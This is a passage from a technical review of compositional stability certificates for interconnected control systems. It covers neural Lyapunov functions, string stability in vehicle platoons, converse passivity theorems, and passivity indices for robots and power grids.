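L_B = ReLU( dVi/dt + αi·Vi + ε_B )

The first term is zero when A is false by a margin ε_A, and the second is zero when B is true by a margin ε_B. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two, with far more weight on the second (for the trucks, 50 against 0.1 on the first). Further terms push Vi to zero at the goal and keep the controller near a conventional one. The gains χi are linear with slope always below one, so they need no penalty.

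The value of this loss does not show whether the certificate is valid. The implication holds if either term is zero, but the loss adds the two. With the published margins, both 1, each term equals 1 at the goal, even though nothing is wrong there. Even a loss of zero would cover only the sampled states. Zhang and colleagues therefore call their functions candidates.

They handle large networks mainly by reusing small ones. In the platoon, each controlled truck adjusts its acceleration to stay midway between the trucks ahead and behind. Each truck's condition involves only that truck and its two neighbours, so a longer platoon repeats situations that already occur among five trucks. The first and last trucks keep their own Lyapunov functions, and all the others share one.

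The published argument matches every inner truck of the long platoon to the third truck of the five-truck platoon. For the second truck, this works only if V1 = V2, because the truck ahead of it is an end truck. Matching the second truck to the second of the five, and the second-last to the fourth, solves the problem. The transfer also requires identical dynamics, although another lemma allows parameters such as the leading truck's speed to vary within a range if the same functions work at the extremes and the parameters enter the equations linearly.

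In tests with a hundred trucks and a hundred drones, the controllers trained on five trucks and four drones had the smallest tracking errors of the three decentralised methods, up to 75% smaller than with reinforcement learning. Training a centralised controller for the hundred drones would have taken about 250 hours. In one of the smaller power-system tests, on five connected microgrids, a reinforcement learning method with a learned Lyapunov function did better than NeurISS, scoring 2,235 against 2,027. These results show that the training produces good controllers, but they are not evidence that Lemma 1 holds for the trained functions.

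### Checking the functions part by part

*Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) supplies the missing check for a system with 20 state variables. The system consists of ten weakly coupled Van der Pol oscillators, which are standard nonlinear examples with two variables each. Time is reversed so that each oscillator alone returns to zero from nearby states.

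They first train one neural Lyapunov function Vi for each oscillator in isolation. They then look for levels ci < vi such that, in the shell where Vi lies between ci and vi,

∇Vi·( fi(xi) + Σ Gij(xi,xj) ) < 0

for every neighbour state with Vj ≤ vj. Here fi describes the isolated oscillator and Gij the effect of oscillator j on it. Each oscillator's guarantee assumes that the others stay inside their own regions, which sounds circular. It is sound because all of them start inside and none can be the first to leave. The states must therefore move into the smaller regions Vi ≤ ci, and the check repeats from there. Close to the origin, where V and its rate of change both approach zero, the method switches to quadratic functions and the linearised equations.

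The satisfiability solver dReal checks the inequality over whole regions instead of at samples. The method bounds each neighbour's effect separately and adds the bounds, so each query involves at most two oscillators and has at most four variables instead of 20. This works for much larger systems than a direct check could handle, but it assumes that every neighbour has its worst-case effect at the same time.

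This approach certifies a smaller region, because Liu and colleagues had to shrink the level sets of the isolated oscillators by a common factor until the check succeeded. For the network with fewer couplings, the best neural functions reached a factor of 0.33, compared with 0.15 for sum-of-squares polynomials. For the network with more couplings, the factors were 0.23 and 0.09. Neural functions with two layers of 20 neurons certified no region for this second network, but two other neural network designs did, so the failure was not a sign of instability. The successful neural checks took between 5 and 13 hours on a 32-core machine. The resulting proof applies only to the stated equations and couplings.

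### String stability

A chain in which each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead has no loops, so if every vehicle is ISS, the whole chain is too, whatever the gains. Disturbances can still grow from one vehicle to the next. If each vehicle amplifies a change of speed by 10%, the twentieth follower's change is 6.7 times as large as the leader's. String stability means that disturbances do not grow along the chain.

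*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* uses a version called scalable ISS. It is the ISS bound for the largest state in the network, with functions β and γ that do not depend on the number of subsystems. For a system that evolves in steps k = 0, 1, 2, …, with disturbances di, it is enough to find functions Vi and non-negative gains γij such that

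Vi(k+1) ≤ Σ γij·Vj(k) + ψ·|di(k)|,  Σ γij ≤ 1 − ε for every i

where both sums include subsystem i itself. The largest Vi then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ε per step, apart from new disturbances, which can never add more than (ψ/ε)·max |di| in total. This limit is the same for five vehicles and five hundred.

A spectral radius test would not detect disturbances that grow along the chain. Suppose each vehicle's next V is 0.5 times its own current value plus 0.6 times its predecessor's. In a one-way chain, every eigenvalue of the gain matrix is then 0.5, so any finite chain settles. But a lasting disturbance grows by a factor of 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2 from one vehicle to the next. The row condition detects this growth because the row sum, 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, exceeds 1.

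The method trains the functions, gains and controllers together and passes them to a neural network verifier. If the verifier finds a state that violates the conditions, the method adds that state and 20 nearby variants to the training data and tries again. The platoon needed two rounds, the drones three and the microgrids six. The method handled a platoon of 50 in about 18 minutes by checking only one member of each group of equivalent vehicles. Training and checking all 50 vehicles separately exceeded the four-hour limit.

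In a simulated platoon with a speed disturbance of amplitude 7 m/s, the original controller amplified the disturbance by a factor of up to 4.6 between neighbouring vehicles. The maximum factor was 1.116 with the NeurISS controller and 0.993 with the new one. These results are consistent with Lemma 1, which guarantees convergence but does not limit growth along a chain. The new certificate bounds the response of the whole platoon regardless of its length. It does not directly guarantee a factor below one between each pair of neighbours, so the 0.993 is a separate simulation result.

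### What the methods need to know about a neighbour

The 2025 method comes closest to handling a subsystem without known equations. It learns a neural model of each subsystem from data and adds a safety margin for the model's error. The margin covers the largest error at any sampled point, plus an allowance for the gaps between points. That allowance depends on a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, which limits how sharply the next state can change with the current one. The paper assumes this constant is known from physics. The method also samples on a regular grid over the states of the subsystem and its neighbours, but an outsider usually cannot set or even measure those states.

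| Method | What it uses about the neighbours | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| NeurISS (Zhang and colleagues) | Their states, their functions Vj and how they enter the subsystem's dynamics | Candidate functions, trained on samples |
| Vector Lyapunov functions (Liu and colleagues) | Their functions Vj, their allowed regions and the coupling terms Gij | A proof for the stated equations |
| Scalable ISS (*Scalable Synthesis and Verification*) | Their states, functions Vj and gains, with sampled data on the dynamics | A proof if the assumed Lipschitz constant is right |

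An opaque neighbouring subsystem supplies none of this by itself. Its supplier might keep the equations secret and publish only, say, a bound on how far the interface signals can deviate for each value of Vj. The engineer of the adjacent subsystem could then check their own half of the condition, but would still have to trust that the neighbour's Vj decreases when it should.

### A field test: adaptive cruise control

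Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap to the car ahead. Its code is private, and the car in front may come from any maker, so a line of such cars is an interconnection of opaque third-party controllers. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) measured how seven 2018 models from two makes behave in this position, in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*

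Each car followed a lead car through a programme of speed changes, over more than 1,200 miles in all. The team then fitted a simple model to each car's response:

dv/dt = k1·[ s(t−τ) − d − h·v(t) ] + k2·[ v_ahead(t−τ) − v(t) ]

Here s is the gap, d the gap at standstill, h the desired time gap, v the car's speed and τ the sensor delay. The fitted models of all seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings.

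The fitted numbers also show by how much they fail. Without the delay, a speed wave of frequency ω changes in size from one car to the next by a factor whose square is

(k1² + k2²ω²) / ( (k1 − ω²)² + (k1·h + k2)²ω² )

This is at most one at every frequency exactly when k1·h² + 2·k2·h ≥ 2. For the fourteen fitted models, the left-hand side lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so none of them meets the condition, and the delay makes it harder to meet. Small errors in the fit are therefore unlikely to have changed this result.

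For one model, the team also tested a real platoon of seven identical cars behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The last slowed by 25 mph, which took it below its cruise control's minimum speed, and the system returned control to the driver. The slowdown grew from 6 to 25 mph, or about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow by only 21 mph.

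A longer time gap would help, but it takes up more road. With this car's fitted k1 and k2 and no delay, the gap would have to be about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8.

Some disturbances can die out even when a system is string unstable. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, also found that models fitted to a 2015 luxury electric car were string unstable, yet some disturbances died out in simulated platoons of moderate length. The systems may also be better than human drivers, but the test of seven models did not settle this.

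The platoon test could expose the problem without the carmakers revealing any code, because a single growing disturbance is enough to show that a platoon amplifies disturbances. Showing that it does not amplify them would have been much harder, since a test covers only the disturbances tried.

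## What must be known about an opaque counterpart

Engineers often have to finish a controller before they know what it will connect to. A robot arm, for example, may touch a table, a spring or a person's hand. The usual reasoning about such cases has four steps:

1. If the counterpart can be anything at all, only a subsystem that ignores its input is safe.
2. If the counterpart is passive but otherwise unknown, a passive subsystem with some loss to spare is safe.
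3. A subsystem that is not passive is unsafe with at least one passive counterpart.
4. The engineer should therefore make the subsystem passive, as seen from the connection.

The published proofs of step 3 do not cover every neural controller. The advice in step 4 also assumes that real counterparts are passive, and that the subsystem might be connected to any passive counterpart rather than a few known kinds.

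### No assumption, no guarantee

Two strong lags in series can destabilise even a very weak lag, as in the ring of three, and so can a constant gain followed by a delay. For a weak lag with a gain of 0.1, for example, a constant gain of 14.2 and a delay of three-eighths of a cycle make a sine wave of 1 radian per time unit return in step with itself and slightly larger.

The same construction works against any linear time-invariant subsystem that responds to its input, because a counterpart with a higher gain can make up for a weaker response. *Generalized Necessary and Sufficient Robust Boundedness Results for Feedback Systems* (Cyrus and Lessard, 2021) mentions a constant gain followed by a delay as a standard worst case in such proofs.

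If the engineer knows only that the counterpart's gain is at most α, then by the small-gain theorem, keeping the engineer's own gain below 1/α is enough to make the loop stable. In *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, Khong and van der Schaft (2018) proved that this condition is also necessary if a single bound on the loop's gain must hold for every such counterpart. Their proof covers linear time-invariant subsystems and some time-varying ones built from them. As α grows, the permitted gain shrinks to zero.

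Cyrus and Lessard also list a small-gain converse by Shamma (1991) for nonlinear subsystems in discrete time. It requires fading memory, an assumption that lets a linear system approximate the response. Some neural controllers with internal memory may satisfy this assumption.

### Passive but otherwise unknown

The amplifying counterpart above needs a power source if its signals are physical, and a table or a spring has none. *Converse passivity theorems* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2017) argues that it is reasonable to treat a robot's unknown surroundings as passive because the robot and its surroundings exchange force and velocity, whose product is power.

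Suppose the engineer's subsystem is output strictly passive, meaning that ∫u1·y1 dt ≥ ε·∫|y1|² dt for some ε > 0 when it starts with an empty store. Let an external signal e1 act on it, with e2 = 0. For any passive counterpart that also starts empty,

∫ e1·y1 dt = ∫ u1·y1 dt + ∫ u2·y2 dt ≥ ε·∫ |y1|² dt

The gain from e1 to y1 is therefore at most 1/ε. For a lag of gain k, ε is 1/k, so no passive counterpart can raise the gain above that of the lag alone.

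Colgate and Hogan proved in 1988 that passivity is also necessary for linear time-invariant subsystems with one input and one output. According to Khong and van der Schaft, the proof uses Nyquist's test, which determines a loop's stability from its frequency response. For any subsystem that is not passive, the proof constructs a passive counterpart that makes the loop fail the test.

Stramigioli obtained a version of this result for nonlinear state-space systems in 2015. If a subsystem is not passive, then for any number K there is a passive counterpart that extracts more than K units of energy from it. The counterpart may be different for each K, so this does not show that the energy extracted in any single loop grows without bound.

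The 2018 paper by Khong and van der Schaft proves necessity in terms of gain. It covers bounded subsystems of the form G + Δ, where G is linear and time-invariant and Δ is linear and passive but may vary with time. Its three theorems say when one bound on the loop's gain holds for a whole class of counterparts:

| Counterparts | External signals | Condition on the engineer's subsystem |
|---|---|---|
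| All bounded passive ones | e1 and e2 | Strictly passive: ∫u1·y1 dt ≥ δ·∫\|u1\|² dt + ε·∫\|y1\|² dt, with δ and ε positive |
| All output strictly passive ones | e1 and e2 | Output strictly passive |
| All bounded passive ones | e1 only, with the gain measured from e1 to y1 | Output strictly passive |

Strict passivity is a strong requirement because the output must respond instantly to the input, which does not happen in most mechanical systems or in the lag. The version with e1 alone avoids this requirement and suits a robot when outside forces act only on its side.

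The middle row is overstated. A subsystem whose output is always zero is output strictly passive, but it does not limit how strongly the counterpart amplifies e2, and output strictly passive counterparts can have any finite gain. Khong and Kao (2019) use this example in *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* to show that output strict passivity does not guarantee a common bound. They also prove that if both sides are linear and time-invariant and each loop only has to be stable by itself, plain passivity is necessary and sufficient for stability with all output strictly passive counterparts.

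### How the proof works, and where it stops

The proof for e1 alone compares two quantities:

σ0 = ∫ ( |y1|² − γ²|e1|² ) dt,  σ1 = ∫ (e1 − u1)·y1 dt

The first is at most zero when the loop's gain is at most γ. The second is the energy that flows into the counterpart, so it is non-negative if the counterpart is passive. Stability with every passive counterpart therefore means that σ0 ≤ 0 whenever σ1 ≥ 0. A theorem by Megretski and Treil, the S-procedure lossless theorem, turns this implication into a single inequality. It says that some number μ ≥ 0 satisfies σ0 + μ·σ1 ≤ 0 for all signals the subsystem can produce. Setting e1 = 0 gives

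μ·∫ u1·y1 dt ≥ ∫ |y1|² dt

which is output strict passivity with ε = 1/μ.

The theorem requires the possible signals to form a vector space, so the sum of any two must also be possible. A linear subsystem meets this requirement, but one that contains a ReLU network generally does not. The 2017 version of the paper claimed the result for every bounded time-invariant subsystem, including nonlinear ones, but the 2018 version narrowed the claim.

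Cyrus and Lessard found an algebraic proof that does not require the engineer's own system to be linear. However, the destabilising counterpart it constructs may respond to inputs before they arrive, which no real device can do.

A simpler argument shows that a memoryless neural controller y1 = φ(u1) must be passive if the loop is to return to zero with every passive counterpart. Suppose the controller is not passive, so that some input u0 gives φ(u0) = −c·u0 with c > 0. Connect it to a lag of gain 1/c, which is passive. If the lag's state starts at −u0, the controller receives u0 and returns −c·u0, which holds the state at −u0. The loop therefore never returns to zero, even though it has no external input.

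If the linearisation of a smooth controller with memory gives out energy at some frequency, a linear passive counterpart can destabilise the linearised loop, and the real loop then also leaves its equilibrium. The remaining cases are subsystems with memory that are passive for small signals but not for large ones. A neural controller attached to a robot can easily be of this kind, and the gain theorems do not settle whether every such subsystem has a passive counterpart that destabilises it.

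A different necessity result in the 2017 paper does cover nonlinear subsystems. The closed loop can be passive with respect to both e1 and e2 only if both parts are passive. In the proof, setting e2 = −y1 makes the counterpart's input zero and leaves only the energy flowing into the engineer's side. The result matters to an engineer who wants to use the loop as a passive part of a larger system.

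### A stable device made unstable by a spring and a mass

Let a device respond to a force u1 with a velocity y1 through two lags in series, each with gain 1. It is stable alone. For a sinusoidal force of frequency ω, the sign of the average power it absorbs is the sign of

Re G(jω) = (1 − ω²)/(1 + ω²)²

where G is the device's frequency response. Below ω = 1, the device absorbs energy like a damper. Above it, the two lags together delay the velocity by more than a quarter of a cycle, so the device pushes energy out and has negative resistance. At ω = 2 the value is −0.12.

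Attach one end of a spring of stiffness 0.5 to the device and a free mass of 0.125 to the other end. With spring force F and mass velocity v, the counterpart is

dF/dt = 0.5·(u2 − v),  0.125·dv/dt = F,  y2 = F

It is passive, since its stored energy F² + v²/16 changes at exactly the rate u2·y2. It resonates at ω = 2, a frequency at which the device gives out energy. The loop's eigenvalues are about 0.029 ± 2.04j, so the oscillation doubles in size about every eight cycles. For a soft spring, the growth rate is close to −½ times the stiffness times Re G at the resonant frequency, which gives 0.03 here.

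If the mass is 2 instead of 0.125, the resonance moves to ω = 0.5 and the loop settles. The device would have passed a test with the heavier mass, even though it is not passive.

Khong and van der Schaft use a simpler example, a mass with negative damping attached to an ideal spring. It also oscillates with growing amplitude, but the mass's speed would grow without bound even if the spring were removed.

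### Are real counterparts passive?

People are the best-studied case, because a remotely operated robot has a human hand at one end. *Is the Human Operator in a Teleoperation System Passive?* (Dyck, Jazayeri and Tavakoli) describes an experiment in which a 23-year-old man held the handle of a robot that nudged his hand. When he relaxed, the fitted model of his arm was passive in all five trials. When he tried to keep his hand still, it was not passive in seven of ten trials, including all five with the gentler pushes. The researchers excluded an asymmetric part of the measured stiffness, which is never passive, as probable measurement error, so the arm may have been non-passive in more trials than they counted.

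Data from one subject cannot show how common non-passive behaviour is, but the mechanism is plausible. Dyck (2013) traces the behaviour to the nervous system's control of position. A person who holds a handle still is acting as a controller, and muscles supply the power.

Whether a counterpart is passive also depends on which signals are taken as its input and output. Shahbazi, Atashzar and colleagues (2018), in *Position-Force Domain Passivity of the Human Arm in Telerobotic Systems*, model the arm as a mass M on a spring of stiffness K with damping. From force to velocity, this model is passive at every frequency. From force to position, it is passive only up to ω = √(K/M). Designers may send position rather than velocity because position errors build up when a robot receives only velocity. But force times position is not power, so the physical argument for passivity no longer applies.

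Black and Salcudean (2025), in *Linearity, Time Invariance, and Passivity of a Novice Person in Human Teleoperation*, report a more favourable result. Twelve people wearing mixed-reality headsets moved a real tool to follow a virtual one. The energy calculated from the tools' motion stayed positive for every person, and the fitted models were passive up to about 4.6 Hz. The test movements reached only about 0.63 Hz, so the 4.6 Hz limit is an extrapolation. Black and Salcudean also assumed attentive, willing followers.

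A person's behaviour can also depend on the machine. In *Passivity-based Semi-autonomous Rotational Motion Navigation for Rigid-body Networks*, Terunuma, Nakamura and Hatanaka (2026) had a trained operator steer simulated bodies in virtual reality. The fitted model of the operator was passive when the controller's coupling gain was 3.0, but at 2.5 it was not passive above about 2 radians per second. This is weak evidence for the exact threshold, because the study used one operator and the model fitted new data only moderately well. It still illustrates a problem for the four-step argument, which treats the counterpart as fixed while the engineer adjusts the controller. A person or a learning agent may stop being passive in response to the adjustment.

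Objects can also supply energy. Black and Salcudean give the example of a robot operating inside a beating heart. Atashzar, Shahbazi and colleagues designed a controller for rehabilitation systems in which the environment may not be passive (*A Passivity-based approach for Stable Patient-Robot Interaction in Haptics-enabled Rehabilitation Systems*, 2016).

An electrical load that only consumes energy can still be non-passive around its operating point, where the stability proof requires passivity. For example, a power supply that draws a constant 4 kW takes 10 A at 400 V. If the voltage rises by 1 V, the current falls by about 0.025 A, so for small changes the supply acts like a resistance of −40 ohms, which is not passive.

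There is even less reason to expect learned agents to be passive. If two programs exchange set-points or prices, the product of the signals is not power, so physics places no limit on it. Training an agent to complete a task does not make it passive either, unless its designer adds that requirement. The assumption of passivity then needs support from tests on the agent, a contract with its supplier, or a device that enforces passivity at the connection.

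### When the engineer knows more than passivity

Step 3 tests whether a device is safe with every passive counterpart. The device with two lags fails that test, but it is safe with many passive counterparts. If the far end of its spring is fixed to a wall instead of a free mass, the loop is stable for every stiffness below 2. An ideal spring has no losses, so the engineer needs to know only an upper limit on stiffness and that no mass is attached to the other end. Black and Salcudean cite work by Willaert and colleagues (2009) on "bounded environment" passivity, which also uses limits on the environment.

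Guaranteed energy losses in the counterpart help in a similar way. Khong and Kao give the exact trade-off for linear time-invariant pairs: the more energy every counterpart is sure to lose, the more the engineer's subsystem may generate. The lowest value of Re G for the two-lag device is −0.125, so it is safe with any counterpart guaranteed to lose energy at a fixed rate above 0.125·|y2|². These counterparts include every lag with a gain below 8, which is also the true limit for a lag connected to this device.

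They also proved a frequency-by-frequency version of small gain. If the only limit on the counterpart is that its gain at each frequency ω is at most γ(ω), the gain of the engineer's subsystem must be less than 1/γ(ω) at every frequency. The subsystem can therefore have high gain at frequencies where the counterpart's gain is known to be low. *Converse negative imaginary theorems* (2023) derives similar exact conditions for negative imaginary counterparts, including classes with limits on their steady-state or instantaneous gain.

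In robotics, knowing how much energy a particular person's arm can absorb can improve performance. *Upper-limb Geometric MyoPassivity Map for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that a controller which dissipates too much energy tracks motion and conveys force less well. It maps the arm's capacity to absorb energy and finds that this capacity rises with muscle activation. *Encoding Biomechanical Energy Margin into Passivity-based Synchronization for Networked Telerobotic Systems* (Zhou, Paik and Atashzar, 2025) builds this capacity into the controller, so that it need not dissipate energy the operator's arm will absorb. The finding about muscle activation does not necessarily conflict with Dyck's trials, because tense muscles may absorb more energy while deliberate corrections of position put energy back in. A controller that relies on the arm's capacity therefore has to account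 for what the person is doing as well as how firmly they grip.

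## Passivity indices and how conservative compositional certificates are

Passivity indices measure how far a subsystem exceeds or falls short of being passive. An engineer can use them to prove that a learned controller that sometimes generates energy is still safe to connect to a subsystem that dissipates enough. But one or two numbers describe a subsystem only roughly, so the test is often conservative, rejecting loops that are in fact stable.

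### Two numbers per subsystem

The input feedforward index ν and the output feedback index ρ are the largest numbers for which some storage function V satisfies

dV/dt ≤ u·y − ν·|u|²  and  dV/dt ≤ u·y − ρ·|y|²

respectively. A positive index is an excess of passivity and a negative one a shortage. Zakeri and Antsaklis (2019), in *Recent Advances in Analysis and Design of Cyber-physical Systems using Passivity Indices*, also describe the indices as gains. One can subtract a gain of up to ν from the subsystem, so that its output becomes y − ν·u, before it stops being passive. Similarly, ρ is the largest gain one can add around it as positive feedback.

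For a linear subsystem with one input and one output, both indices can be read from Nyquist plots. A Nyquist plot is the curve that a frequency response G(jω) traces in the complex plane as ω varies. If the subsystem is stable, ν is the real part of the curve's leftmost point. Likewise, ρ is the real part of the leftmost point of the curve for 1/G(jω), provided that the inverse is also stable. A lag has G(jω) = k/(1 + jω), whose real part is positive but approaches zero at high frequencies, so ν = 0. Its inverse, (1 + jω)/k, traces a vertical line with real part 1/k, so ρ = 1/k.

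For the device made of two lags in series, ν is −0.125, as found earlier. It has no ρ, because the real part of (1 + jω)² is 1 − ω², which has no lower bound. The same is true of any linear subsystem whose response falls off faster than 1/ω. *Relative-Degree Wall Restricts Passivity-Based Stability Analysis in Inverter-Dominant Grids* (2026) finds that a constraint of this kind excludes many detailed models of inverters, the converters that feed direct current into an AC grid. Checking this constraint first takes little work, though a model that meets it may still have no certificate.

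### One side's excess must cover the other's shortage

Suppose each subsystem satisfies the inequality with both terms, −νi·|ui|² and −ρi·|yi|². Adding the inequalities and substituting u1 = −y2 and u2 = y1 gives

d(V1 + V2)/dt ≤ −(ρ1 + ν2)·|y1|² − (ρ2 + ν1)·|y2|²

The total storage therefore falls whenever either output is nonzero, if ρ1 + ν2 > 0 and ρ2 + ν1 > 0. Each sum corresponds to one connection, in which one subsystem's output is the other's input.

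A supplier cannot measure ν and ρ separately and then use both in the supply rate u·y − ρ·|y|² − ν·|u|². Huang and colleagues give the example (s + 1)/(s + 3), which has ν = 1/3 if ρ is zero and ρ = 1 if ν is zero. For very fast signals, its output equals its input, so the supply rate with both values would be (1 − 1/3 − 1)·u², which is negative, and the subsystem fails the condition. It does satisfy a joint form given by Zakeri and Antsaklis, (1 + ρν)·u·y − ρ·|y|² − ν·|u|². Using this form adds a cross term between y1 and y2 to the stability condition.

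Now let the counterpart be a neural controller without memory, y2 = φ(u2), whose owner has verified that

u·φ(u) ≥ −0.3·u² for every u

The controller's passivity shortage is at most 0.3, so ν2 = −0.3 is a valid bound. If the controller is connected to a lag with ρ1 = 1/k, the first sum is positive when 1/k > 0.3, or k < 3.33. The second sum is zero, which is enough here because the controller has no state. The lag's storage function x²/(2k) falls at a rate of at least (1/k − 0.3)·x².

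For the linear map φ(u) = −0.3u, the loop is dx/dt = (−1 + 0.3k)·x, which is unstable above k = 3.33. A test that uses only the number 0.3 therefore cannot allow a larger k.

### The same numbers, a stable loop

Replace the controller with two lags in series, each ten times faster than the first subsystem and with a combined gain of 2.4:

H(s) = 2.4/(1 + s/10)²

Its index is also −0.3, so the rule again guarantees stability only up to k = 3.33, but the loop is stable up to k ≈ 10.1. The shortage of passivity is greatest near ω = 17, where the first lag's response has dropped to about 6% of its steady value, so little of the energy H gives out at that frequency returns to it.

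A shortage can also occur at amplitudes that the loop never reaches. Suppose φ(u) = 0.5u for |u| ≤ 1, and φ(u)/u falls to its lowest value, −0.3, at |u| = 5. With k = 10, the rule rejects the loop, but a state that starts within ±1 stays there as long as the external signal e1 is within ±0.6, because dx/dt = −6x + 10·e1 in that range. The rejection is still correct for the loop as a whole, since a state that starts at 5 moves further from zero.

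The bound on a neural network can itself be loose. Consider

φ(u) = max(0, u) − 0.9·max(0, u − 1)

This network is passive, so the loop is stable for every k. A quick analysis might bound each neuron separately and so include the impossible case where the second neuron is fully active while the first is off. The resulting bound is ν = −0.9, which limits k to 1.11. A tighter analysis of the weights would improve the bound. It takes more computing time, but the owner can do it privately and publish only the better number, without disclosing the weights. A buyer who cannot see the weights cannot make this improvement alone.

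### One number for all operating points

A local index needs to hold only while the input and state stay within stated limits. Take dx/dt = −x + x³ + u with y = x. The storage function V = ½x² gives

dV/dt = u·y − (1 − x²)·y²

If |x| never exceeds r, the index ρ is 1 − r². For r = 0.5 it is 0.75, and an input within ±0.375 keeps the state in that range. The index is zero at r = 1 and negative for larger r. Zakeri and Antsaklis (2019), in *Passivity and Passivity Indices of Nonlinear Systems Under Operational Limitations using Approximations*, report the same pattern in a system whose index is 0.35 when the state stays within a radius of 2.47. They replace the dynamics with polynomials plus error bounds and use a sum-of-squares program to search for the storage function.

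To use local indices, the suppliers must exchange signal limits as well as indices, because each index is valid only while the other side keeps its signals within those limits. Both sides do so if the state starts in a level set of the combined storage function that lies inside both permitted regions. Checking this requires comparing the storage functions with the limits, so the two indices alone are not enough.

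### One number for all channels

A subsystem with several inputs and outputs may lose much energy through one channel and little through another. A single index has to describe the weakest. Ru, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix-Valued Passivity Indices*, replace ν and ρ with symmetric matrices Φ and Ξ:

dV/dt ≤ uᵀy − uᵀΦu − yᵀΞy

The rule becomes Φ1 + Ξ2 ≻ 0 and Φ2 + Ξ1 ≻ 0, where ≻ 0 means that every eigenvalue is positive. Their theorem on asymptotic stability also allows zero eigenvalues, but that condition is too weak to guarantee asymptotic stability. The earlier pair of integrators satisfies it with all four matrices equal to zero, yet circles forever.

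In their example of a generator with two channels, Ξ is diagonal, with entries of about 0.025 and 0.75. If a static feedback matrix has 0.1 in its first diagonal entry and both off-diagonal entries, the matrix rule allows a second diagonal entry as low as −0.67. The scalar rule uses 0.025 for both channels, so that entry must be at least 0.05. The matrix rule is still conservative, because simulations also settled with a feedback matrix that neither rule certifies.

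In general, no single matrix is best. For another subsystem, Ru and colleagues computed two valid matrices, one with the largest trace and one with the largest minimum eigenvalue. Which one came closer to the true threshold depended on the feedback matrix. A supplier who publishes one matrix in advance therefore has to guess which directions the buyer's subsystem will use.

### The May 2026 power-system study

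Ru, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward less conservative distributed stability analysis of power systems*, apply matrix indices to power grids. Their inequality uses the rate of change of the output:

dVi/dt ≤ uiᵀ(dyi/dt) − yiᵀSi(dyi/dt)

The matrix S_i describes device i, S_net describes the power lines, and S_dev contains the device matrices as blocks. The grid is stable if S_dev + S_net ≻ 0, but a control centre has to collect the matrices to check this. A second test compares only the smallest eigenvalues, so the centre can publish one number and each device can check itself against it.

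Their three-bus grid connects a generator and two kinds of inverter. The smallest eigenvalue of S_net is about −2.68, so under the second test every device needs an index above 2.68. In Case P, the entry for the channel linking power and voltage angle is only 1.86 for the generator but 3.47 for one inverter. (The text and the matrix numbering are inconsistent about which inverter.) The remaining entries are 2.68. The grid fails the second test because of the generator, but in the matrix test the inverter's surplus covers the deficit, and the grid is in fact stable.

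On the larger test system, a modified 118-bus grid with 41 generators and 33 inverters, Ru and colleagues compared the matrix test's stability boundary with the one from an eigenvalue analysis of the full model. The two boundaries stayed close as the load rose, though the gap widened slightly at heavy load. Giving the centre a small matrix from each device, rather than its full model, therefore removed much of the conservatism.

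However, the proof requires symmetric matrices. They are symmetric if the lines are lossless and no device uses cross-channel control. Otherwise, Ru and colleagues use the symmetric part, ½(S + Sᵀ), as an approximation. The three-bus tests include line losses, so even the Case P result is approximate.

Dropping the other part can make the test unsafe. Consider two lightly damped oscillators:

d²x1/dt² + 0.1·dx1/dt + x1 = −0.2·x2
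d²x2/dt² + 0.1·dx2/dt + x2 = 0.2·x1

The coupling matrix has off-diagonal entries of 0.2 and −0.2, so its symmetric part is zero. The approximate test therefore treats the oscillators as separate and stable, and accepts them. The coupled pair is actually unstable, and its oscillations grow at a rate of about 0.05. The close match on the 118-bus grid suggests that the dropped part mattered little there, but that does not carry over to other grids.

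### One number for all frequencies

*Generalized Passivity Sensitivity Methodology for Small-Signal Stability Analysis* (2025) shows that a single index can hide opposite effects at different frequencies. Raising one gain in the loop that a converter uses to track the grid's phase improved passivity up to about 20 Hz but worsened it between 20 and 200 Hz. *Positive Damping Region* (2026) therefore tunes inverters to reach a required index only over a low-frequency band, much as some grid codes do, so another condition has to cover the remaining frequencies.

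A multiplier is a matrix Π(jω) that weights inputs and outputs differently at each frequency. The subsystem must satisfy

∫ [y; u]ᴴ Π(jω) [y; u] dω ≥ 0

where y and u are now the signals' frequency spectra and ᴴ is the conjugate transpose. This is an integral quadratic constraint (IQC). A constant Π gives an ordinary quadratic supply rate. In the loop with H, a multiplier can apply passivity below ω = 10, where H absorbs energy, and small gain above it. This proves stability for k up to 8.4 instead of 3.33, but both owners have to agree on the switching frequency before they test.

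A small-phase condition closes the rest of the gap. Passivity requires each linear subsystem to shift a sine wave by at most 90 degrees. Small phase requires only that the two shifts total less than 180 degrees in either direction, so one subsystem can exceed 90 degrees if the other stays far enough below it. In the example, the total reaches 180 degrees at ω ≈ 11. Using small phase below that frequency and small gain above it gives the true limit, k ≈ 10.1.

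With several channels, the frequency response is a matrix A, whose phases are defined through its numerical range, the set of complex numbers xᴴAx for all vectors x of length one. If this range does not contain zero, the two rays from zero that just touch it give the smallest and largest phase. *Phase Analysis of MIMO LTI Systems* (2019) uses this definition to prove a small-phase theorem. According to *Mixed Small Gain and Phase Theorem* (2025), the range sometimes contains zero in real systems. The small-phase theorem is also harder to extend to many subsystems in series than the small-gain theorem. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) extends it to subsystems whose numerical ranges are compact enough and far enough from zero.

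Two geometric tests combine gain and phase. A scaled relative graph maps each input x to a point in the plane whose distance from zero is the amplification |Ax|/|x| and whose angle is the angle between x and Ax. The Davis-Wielandt shell is three-dimensional, with xᴴAx giving the horizontal position and |Ax|² the height. *When Small Gain Meets Small Phase* (2022) recovers both the small-gain and small-phase theorems from the shell.

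Huang and colleagues explain that the loop is stable if, at every frequency, the shell of G does not touch the shell of −H⁻¹/τ for any τ in (0, 1], where τ scales the loop from almost disconnected to full strength. Small gain separates the shells with a horizontal plane, while the passivity indices use a vertical plane that must stay in the same place at every frequency. The full shell test accepts any gap between the shells, so it is the least conservative of the three, but it takes the most computation.

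| Test | What the owners must share or agree on |
|---|---|
| Passivity indices | One or two numbers each |
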